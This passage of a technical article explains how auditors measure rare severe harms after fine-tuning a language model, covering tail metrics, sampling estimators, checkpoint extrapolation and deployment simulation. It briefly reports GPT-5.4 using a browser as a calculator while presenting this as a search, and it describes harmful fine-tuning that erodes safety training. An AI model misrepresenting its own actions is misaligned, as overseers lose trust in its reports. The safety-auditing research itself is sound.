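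The expected maximum is easier to interpret. An auditor draws k responses to each prompt, keeps the worst score, and averages these scores over the prompts. If severe outputs are equally likely on every prompt, ten responses per prompt give 0.19 for the base model and 1.19 for R, and 1,000 give 10.4 and 67.1. With 100,000, both models score about 100, so the measure no longer distinguishes them.

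A related measure is the chance of at least one severe output in k responses, which is 1 − (1 − r)^k for a severe-output rate r. Over 1,000 responses, that chance is 9.5% for the base model and 67% for R. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies this formula to attacks on chatbots. For more capable models, a larger share of the risk came from prompts that looked safe when the software always picked the most likely token.

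*ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023) objects that such figures depend on k, which makes them hard to compare between studies, and that they count one toxic response out of k the same as k of them. The second point matters when harm is concentrated on a few prompts. If all severe outputs are responses to desperate users, who send 1% of prompts, and the auditor draws ten responses per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one severe output rises only sevenfold, from 0.096% to 0.69%, when severe outputs become eleven times as common.

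### Tail-weighted distances

Another approach keeps the distance but restricts it to the tail. Energy distance depends on the squared gap between the two models' cumulative curves of severity scores, F(z) and G(z), and a weight w(z) can remove everything below a threshold:

D = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² × w(z) dz

Weather forecasters use the same weighting in the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, which compares a forecast distribution with what happened. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), a comparison of an AI weather model with a conventional one, calls it the most widely used score of its type. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) proves that you can get the same result by raising every value below the threshold to the threshold and then computing the ordinary score, so the calculation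 needs no special software.

Without a weight, D is 0.0001 for R and 0.01 for a model that turned 10% of its answers from polite to mildly rude. With the weight's threshold at a score of 1, the rude model's distance falls to zero and R's stays at about 0.0001. The weight removes mild changes but doesn't enlarge rare ones, because D still squares a small gap in probability. The weighted measure also ignores everything below the threshold, so *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) combines weighted and unweighted scores.

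The Anderson-Darling statistic, a classical test of whether a sample fits a distribution, gives the tails more weight by dividing the squared gap by F × (1 − F), which is small at both ends of the scale. It then averages the result over the reference distribution. With the base model as the reference, the statistic is 1.0 for the rude model and 0.0002 for R. The rude model's value is about 5,000 times R's, compared with about 9,900 times without the division. The division helps so little because the statistic averages over the base model's outputs, few of which are in the tail, and because it uses only the order of the severity scores. Adding up the same weighted gaps along the severity scale instead gives 1.01 for the rude model and 0.99 for R.

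A scoring rule is proper if honest forecasts get the best expected score. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts with different tail behaviour, because a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution. A small score difference therefore doesn't prove that two tails match.

Looking only at the severe outputs can be misleading. Forecasters have learned not to judge forecasts only on the occasions when something extreme happened, because this penalises even skilful forecasters, a problem known as the *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). An auditor who compares the average severity of outputs above a threshold faces a similar problem. With the threshold at 50, the base model's severe outputs average 100. If fine-tuning added outputs with a score of 60, amounting to 1% of all responses,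 the average would fall to about 60 even though severe outputs had become about a hundred times as common. CVaR would rise, because it always averages over the same share of outputs.

### Limiting how many prompts get worse

Prompts have a tail too, made up of the few on which fine-tuning did the most damage. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a set of harmful requests, each paired with an approved safe response, and define the degradation on a request as

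Δ = ln(probability of the safe response before / probability after)

Many defences limit the average of Δ. If the approved responses were samples from the base model, this average would estimate KL(base‖fine-tuned). Entesari and Fazlyab prove that such a limit permits frequent large regressions. Let μ be the limit and τ the largest acceptable degradation on any one request. A model could degrade by slightly more than τ on a share α of requests, stay unchanged on the rest, and have an average only just above α × τ. Any share below μ / τ is therefore possible. With μ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, responses to almost 10% of requests could get unacceptably worse.

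They address this by limiting the share itself, so that Δ exceeds τ on at most a share α of requests. Training can't use a plain count of these requests, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so there is no way to tell which direction is better. They therefore replace the count with a smoother function that is never below it. With an exponential function, the limit would become a limit on entropic risk. In their main experiments they used a ramp, max(1 + 10 × (Δ − τ), 0), with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

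At those values the ramp equals 10 × Δ wherever Δ is positive, so the requirement is that average degradation, counting improvements as zero, stays at or below 0.005. This ensures that no more than 5% of requests degrade by more than 0.1. But it is still a limit on an average, although a very strict one that improvements elsewhere can't offset. The experiments therefore don't show that limiting a share works better than limiting an average equally strictly.

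They trained three models on safe responses and then on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half consisting of harmful requests and answers. A classifier estimated the probability that each response to 700 new harmful requests was harmful. The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-4B on a sentiment task, averaged over three runs, and includes three of the seven competing defences.

| Method | Probability above 0.4 | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Task accuracy |
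|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 35.0% | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.961 | 94.0% |
| No defence | 54.6% | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.992 | 97.3% |
| Vaccine | 68.8% | 0.611 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 96.3% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 0.287 | 0.774 | 0.965 | 95.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 0.298 | 0.721 | 0.970 | 95.2% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 34.0% | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.947 | 95.7% |

The new method kept the model about as safe as it had been, with little loss of accuracy. The 99th percentile differs little between the methods. It depends on seven requests, and it was already 0.961 before the task training, close to the maximum of 1. These percentiles also reflect the classifier's confidence that a response was harmful, not how much harm the response could do.

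On the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, SafeLoRA and AsFT had lower 90th percentiles than the new method on all three tasks. After training on mathematics, the 90th percentile was 0.760 with SafeLoRA and 0.801 with AsFT. With the new method it rose from 0.781 before training to 0.857, though the model solved more of the problems (32.5%, against 25.8% with SafeLoRA and 23.5% with AsFT). The share of responses above 0.4 barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.8%, so reporting only that share would have missed a possible worsening higher up the scale. The runs varied enough that the rise in the 90th percentile could be chance.

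### The objection that severity scales are arbitrary

CVaR depends heavily on the score given to severe outputs, and nobody can demonstrate that encouraging a suicide is exactly 100 times as bad as a rude remark. If severe outputs scored 10 instead of 100, CVaR over the worst 1% would be 1.09 for the base model and 1.99 for R. If they scored 1,000, it would be 10.99 and 110.89. R is worse in each case, but its CVaR on the first scale is the same as the base model's when severe outputs score 100, so a fixed limit such as "no more than 5" is meaningless unless the scale is specified.

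One reply is to report rates at several severity thresholds, since people then need to agree only on how to rank harms. At a threshold of 1 the rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, and at a threshold of 100 it rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, so nearly all the change is in the most severe outputs. An auditor who published only the lower threshold would report a relative rise of only 10%, so the thresholds should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

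Domingues and colleagues tested how much their thresholds mattered by recalculating their results for 15 combinations of the misalignment and coherence cut-offs. At most, two neighbouring models swapped places in the original ranking of eight. This is reassuring for broad changes in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about rare harms, where two thresholds can give ratios as different as 1.1 and 11.

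Wang, Yi and colleagues average the share of toxic outputs over many thresholds so that the result does not depend on a single cut-off. But if the thresholds are evenly spaced over the whole scale, this average equals the mean score, which gives rare harms little weight, so the benefit of using separate thresholds is lost.

People may disagree about how to rank harms, such as whether leaking someone's medical records is worse than a racial slur. No choice of thresholds on a single severity scale can settle that, but reporting a separate rate for each kind of harm avoids the comparison.

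### Stochastic dominance

First-order stochastic dominance compares two models at every severity threshold. The base model dominates a fine-tuned model in safety if, at every threshold, the share of its outputs that reach the threshold is no larger than the fine-tuned model's. The base model's average severity is then no higher on any scale that keeps the harms in the same order. The base model dominates R, so R is not safer on average under any scale that treats severe harm as worse than rudeness and rudeness as worse than a good answer.

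Often neither model dominates. Suppose fine-tuning reduced rude answers from 0.99% to 0.49% of outputs but doubled severe ones from 0.01% to 0.02%. The fine-tuned model is better at the lower threshold and worse at the higher one. Its average severity is higher only if one severe output counts for more than 50 rude ones, so people who disagree about which model has the lower average severity are disagreeing about that ratio.

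Second-order dominance requires one model's CVaR to be no higher than the other's for any share of outputs, from the very worst to all of them. It can rank some pairs of models that first-order dominance can't, but the result again depends on the scores given to outputs. The base model dominates this mixed model if severe outputs score 100, but neither dominates if they score 10.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, developed statistical tests for both kinds. Strict dominance is hard to establish from samples, so they measure how far each pair of models departs from it. They ranked 12 models on following instructions, both by dominance and by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often one model's score beats another's. Flan-T5 came sixth by win rate but close to last by dominance, because win rate doesn't measure how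 badly a model loses. If R and the base model were compared on severity, with ties counting as half, R would win 49.95% of the comparisons.

They also ranked five models on toxicity, using ten completions for each of about 20,000 prompts. First- and second-order dominance gave mostly the same ranking. The ranking depended more on whether they scored the completion alone or together with the prompt. Falcon 40B came fourth when they scored only the completion and second when they included the prompt.

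*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent method that, unlike Wasserstein distance, shows the direction of change. It ranks each model's outputs by severity, compares outputs at the same rank, and adds up the gaps in one direction only. The total where the fine-tuned model is worse plus the total where it is better equals the Wasserstein distance. For R, the worsening is 0.1 and the improvement is 0. For the mixed model, they are 0.0099 and 0.0049. Putting extra weight on the most severe ranks makes the measure more sensitive to the tail, and CVaR is one special case of this weighted measure.

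Chittepu and colleagues use this in training by requiring a minimum total improvement over a reference model, and their models gave safer responses than models trained with a limit on average harm. They acknowledge that a large total improvement does not by itself establish dominance. A model could meet the requirement by becoming politer in ordinary answers while its rare severe outputs became more common. An auditor should therefore set a limit on the worsening rather than a minimum for the improvement.

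## Estimating how often rare severe outputs occur

All measures of the tail depend on how often severe outputs occur, which an auditor has to estimate from a limited number of responses. The simplest method is plain sampling, in which the auditor draws n responses at the settings users will have, has a judge score them, and divides the number of severe outputs by n. For a rare harm, the estimate will often be zero.

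### When a sample contains no severe outputs

If the severe-output rate is r, the chance that n independent responses contain no severe output is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a sample without a single severe output gives a 95% upper limit of

r < 3 / n

After 1,000 such responses, the limit is 0.3%. The base model's rate of 0.01% and model R's rate of 0.11% are both below it, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two models.

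Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples of more than 30 people and warns that a count of zero does not show that a treatment is harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thorough the search for side effects was. Similarly, an auditor should ask what share of severe outputs the judge misses. If it misses half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

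An auditor needs about 2,700 responses from model R for a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe output, and about 30,000 from the base model. At 10 million responses a day, users receive 2,700 every 23 seconds. Finding one severe output in 2,700 responses is weak evidence of a change, because 24% of samples that size from the base model also contain at least one.

Measuring a rate takes more responses than detecting a single case. The relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of severe outputs in the sample, so published sample sizes for the same task can differ tenfold depending on the error accepted. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives about a million responses for plain sampling, while *SCARCE* (2026) gives ten million. A million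 responses would contain about ten such events, for an error of about 32%, and ten million would contain about 100, for an error of about 10%.

### The cost of comparing two rare rates

To find out whether fine-tuning raised a rare rate, the auditor has to sample both models. A standard formula for counts of rare events, which appears in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, gives the number of responses needed from each model for an 80% chance of a significant difference:

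n = 7.85 × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Rate before | Rate after | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% (model R) | 9,400 |
| 0.001% | 0.011% | 94,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 236,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 16.5 million |

A well-funded audit could detect an elevenfold rise. Detecting a doubling is expensive, and detecting a 10% rise would take more responses from each model than the chatbot produces in a day. The medical study *Safety of Exercise Testing in the Clinical Chinese Population* planned for the same two rates as those of the base model and R. It calculated that about 25,000 people in each group would give a 99.2% chance of detecting the difference.

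### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the responses from a second, less safe model and then corrects for the switch. Let p(y) be the probability of response y under the tested model and q(y) its probability under the second model. The auditor draws k responses from the second model, and a judge marks each as severe (h = 1) or not (h = 0). For each severe output, the auditor computes the weight p(y) / q(y) from the two models' token probabilities. The estimated severe-output rate is the sum of these weights divided by k:

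estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

A severe output that the second model produces 100 times as often as the tested model does counts as one hundredth of an output. The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every severe output that the tested model can.

Suppose model R's severe outputs take two forms, blunt encouragement with a probability of 0.0010 and gentle agreement with a probability of 0.0001. A second model produces each form in 10% of its responses. The weights are 0.0010 / 0.1 = 0.01 for blunt outputs and 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001 for gentle ones. A typical sample of 500 responses contains 50 of each, so the estimate is

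(50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.001) / 500 = 0.0011

which is R's true rate. The relative error is about 12%, and plain sampling would need about 62,000 responses to match it. With only 500 responses from R itself, the auditor would see no severe output 58% of the time.

The method fails when the second model's severe outputs are mostly of a different kind from the tested model's. Suppose the second model produces gentle agreement in 20% of its responses but blunt encouragement in only 0.01%. The weights are now 0.0005 and 10. About 95% of samples of 500 contain no blunt encouragement, and they give an estimate of about 0.01%, which is the base model's rate, so R would appear unchanged. In most of the remaining samples, a single blunt output raises the estimate to about 2%, which is 18 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong.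 The auditor could not detect the error from the sample, because it contains about 100 severe outputs either way.

As a rough rule, the number of samples needed when using a second model grows as e^KL, where KL is the KL divergence from the tested model's severe outputs to the second model's responses. This divergence is 2.0 nats for the good second model and 8.2 for the bad one, which gives about 7 and 3,700 samples. By the same rule, plain sampling from R needs about 900, so a badly chosen second model can increase the number of samples needed.

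### Harmful answers that appear only after thousands of attempts

Angell and colleagues first used plain sampling to show how much testing a single response per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training. For each request, they generated one response by always picking the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 responses at a temperature of 1. A judge scored all the responses. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

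| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 responses per request. The right-hand column should be read with some caution, because if the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" answer.

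Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request, drawing samples from a less safe variant of each model. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Five hundred responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The researchers also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made things up in response to innocent questions, and the method reduced the number of responses needed by more for the rarer of these faults.

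The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest harms. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by plain sampling. The experiments also covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer.

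### Sampling from the tested model alone

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues needs no second model. It starts many responses at once and pauses them at set points. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in harm, based on the model's internal activity. It then copies responses in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

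Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The software might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004, and 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.98 / 50 = 0.0196. If five of the copies end in severe harm and none of the other responses do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software groups the responses. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. The same responses also give an unbiased estimate if the auditor later changes the definition of a severe output, whereas a second model chosen for one kind of harm may rarely produce another kind.

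### Extrapolating between two checkpoints

An auditor of fine-tuning often has the model's checkpoints from before and after training. The auditor can combine them into a family of models with a setting α, where α = 0 is the base model, α = 1 is the fine-tuned model, and values above 1 exaggerate the change from fine-tuning.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, looked for side effects of fine-tuning by exaggerating the change it made to the model. After a small Llama model was fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, about one in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful, compared with one in 30 in the exaggerated version. Goodfire presents this as a way to detect rare behaviour, not to measure it, because the exaggerated rate is far higher than the real one.

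Extrapolation can estimate the tested model's failure rate from the higher rates of less safe variants. Reichherzer and colleagues credit an early version, logit-path extrapolation, to Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri. It measures the failure rate at several settings between the tested model and a less safe variant, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to the tested model. It can reduce the number of responses needed by up to thirtyfold when sorting prompts that occasionally get a harmful answer from those that almost never do. The estimate can be wrong if the logarithm of the rate stops following a straight line. Like importance sampling, the method can also miss harms that the less safe variant rarely produces.

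Reichherzer and colleagues' own method, ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), needs judged responses at only one setting. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses. Its relative growth is therefore the average relative growth of those probabilities, with common failures counting for more:

slope of ln P(α) = average, over sampled failures y, of the slope of ln p(y)

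Here p(y) is the probability of response y at setting α. The auditor can calculate its slope from the two checkpoints' token probabilities, so one batch of responses gives both the failure rate and the direction of the line. The estimate at another setting β is

P(β) = P(α) × exp((β − α) × slope)

The worked example shows why the choice of setting matters. If we treat each kind of output as a single text, every step multiplies the odds of severe harm by about 11, the same factor as fine-tuning the base model into R. The table gives the results of extrapolating from three settings, assuming no sampling error.

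| Setting α | Severe-output rate there | Slope | Estimate for R (true rate 0.11%) | Estimate for base model (true rate 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.37 | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 2.12 | 0.17% | 0.021% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 1.2% |

At α = 4, severe outputs are already so common that the rate can't keep growing elevenfold, and the flatter slope makes the estimate for R 29 times too high. At α = 2, the line is almost exact, but 1,000 responses would contain only about 12 severe outputs. The best setting is the highest α before the slope starts to flatten.

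ALE finds this setting without a judge. It estimates the KL divergence from the base model at each setting using a small number of responses (128 in the main example). By the chain rule for KL, part of this divergence comes from the change in the failure rate. If the other parts are small, the KL curve has roughly the same shape as the failure-rate curve. The software picks the highest setting at which the inferred log-rate still rises in a straight line, and the judge scores a fresh batch of responses generated at that setting. If more than half of them are failures, ALE gives no estimate.

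### How well extrapolation worked on unsafe code

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on fine-tuning that made failures rarer, so they exaggerated the change in the opposite direction. In their main example, a Qwen3-8B model had to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contained no failures before or after fine-tuning. At the setting ALE chose, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. Measuring both rates by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand responses.

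For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate from a batch of 1,024 judged responses was within a factor of three of the rate found by plain sampling, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The same batch can also provide an importance-sampling estimate, which Reichherzer and colleagues use as a check.

The two estimates were inaccurate in different cases. On short expressions, where the failures took one form, importance sampling from a setting chosen using judged trial runs was usually the most accurate. Its median error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it used about four times as many judged responses.

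On longer functions, some failures of the tested model never appeared in the exaggerated model's responses. For one such failure, the importance sampling estimate from ALE's batch was 1.3% of the true rate, and for another it was 11 times the true rate. Extrapolation was within a factor of 1.4 of the true rate for both. But its estimate was 12% of the true rate for one very rare failure, and five times the true rate for a failure that importance sampling estimated well. An auditor can't know in advance which failures are missing from the batch, so a large gap between the two estimates is a reason to draw more plain samples.

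ALE also works only if fine-tuning changed the rate of the harm. Exaggerating model S would produce more answers in another style but barely increase the number of severe outputs, so the auditor would have no trend to extrapolate. The tests covered one base model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, which is very different from judging whether a chatbot encouraged a desperate user.

### Rare responses and rare prompts

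A harm can be rare because a given prompt seldom causes it or because few people send prompts that can cause it. The methods described so far mostly estimate the probability of harm for a given prompt, and they don't show how often people will send such prompts.

In the version of the example where desperate users send 1% of prompts, model R does severe harm in 11% of its responses to those prompts. An auditor who draws one response to each of 2,700 random prompts has a 95% chance of seeing a severe output. If the auditor instead draws 100 responses to each of 27 random prompts, the chance is 24%, because the 27 prompts usually include none from a desperate user. The 3/n rule assumes independent responses, so it doesn't apply when many responses answer the same prompt.

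Small changes in a request's wording can affect the rate of harmful answers as much as its subject does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of their harmful requests 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful answers was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the rewording that had the highest rate. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

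### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations, to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt a model receives will be. The method first estimates the probability p that each prompt in a test set leads to a particular harmful output. It then keeps the ten highest values, converts each to −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts.

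Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4, and the line predicts the same for each further tenfold increase. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%.

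Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

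Forecasts of the share of prompts that regularly produce harm were off by a factor of six to seven on average. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment were less accurate, off by a factor of about 20 on average when the test set had 1,000 prompts. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, did worse on each measure. It also underestimated how likely the worst prompt was to produce harm 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

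Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test with repeated sampling also gave accurate forecasts. Jones and colleagues always drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real users may change what they ask once they learn what a new model can do, and the researchers did not measure how much error that would add to a forecast.

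### Staged sampling with text access only

Staged sampling splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to build RareTrap, a framework that needs only a model's text responses. They measured outputs that waste computing power, such as answers of 20,000 tokens or more, rather than outputs that harm people.

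Each run starts with up to 1,000 random prompts. The software keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers and varies them to make new prompts, accepting only those whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100. It then repeats the process from the new set. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first answers had at least 878 tokens. The next two cut-offs were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

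0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such answer. The saving is larger for rarer events. In an example from *SCARCE*, staged sampling needs about 100,000 samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, while plain sampling needs ten million.

The estimated rate depends heavily on the source of the prompts. RareTrap builds each prompt from 40 tokens in the vocabulary of either the tested model or a small auxiliary model. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B gave very long answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Across all the models tested, switching the vocabulary changed estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures allow comparisons under fixed conditions and do not estimate how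 often the behaviour occurs in real use. They checked the method against plain sampling in only four cases, none among the rarest.

Staged sampling needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, as answer length does. The severity scores in the worked example are unsuitable because 99% of the base model's responses score 0, so most of the worst tenth would have to be chosen arbitrarily from tied responses. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates. An auditor would need a judge that gives higher scores to near misses, such as a response that starts to agree with a user's despair and then stops.

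### Replaying real conversations

To find out how often a harm will occur in use, an auditor needs prompts like the ones users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, and had a newer model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

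This is plain sampling with realistic prompts, so it has the same limit on rare events. Williams and colleagues planned to detect new kinds of misbehaviour at rates of about 0.003% or more, which is the 3/n limit for 100,000 responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

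Model R's severe-output rate is far above these limits, but the forecasts had other errors. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An underestimate that large could hide R's elevenfold rise. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated software and the real service, and much less from changes in what users asked.

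Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, where accuracy mattered more. It also works without private data, though less accurately. Its average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

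### Which estimator fits which access

| What the auditor can use | Suitable estimators | When they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Text responses only | Plain sampling, ideally on real conversations | The rate is below about 3/n |
| Text responses and a gradual severity score | Staged sampling | Many scores tie, or the prompts are unrealistic |
| The tested model's internal activity | Weighted ensemble | Unfinished responses give little warning of harm |
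| Token probabilities of the tested model and a less safe variant | Importance sampling | The variant rarely writes the tested model's severe outputs |
| Token probabilities of both checkpoints | ALE, with importance sampling as a check | Fine-tuning didn't change the harm's frequency, or the log-rate bends |

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's servers can usually see only the text of its responses. To compare model R with its base model, that customer would need to judge about 9,400 responses from each. A developer with both checkpoints might need only about 1,000 judged responses, and could use some of the judgments saved to check the result on plain samples.

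When estimators disagree, the auditor has to decide whether an overestimate or an underestimate would do more damage. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that this decision can change which estimator is best. They estimated how often very small language models would choose a particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, a form of staged sampling did better than the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate.

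One common penalty, the Itakura-Saito loss, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which plain sampling gives whenever the sample contains no severe output. Parulekar and Liu propose a version that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. For a harm like encouraging suicide, an auditor has good reason to set this extra penalty high and to report the upper end of the plausible range along with the best estimate.
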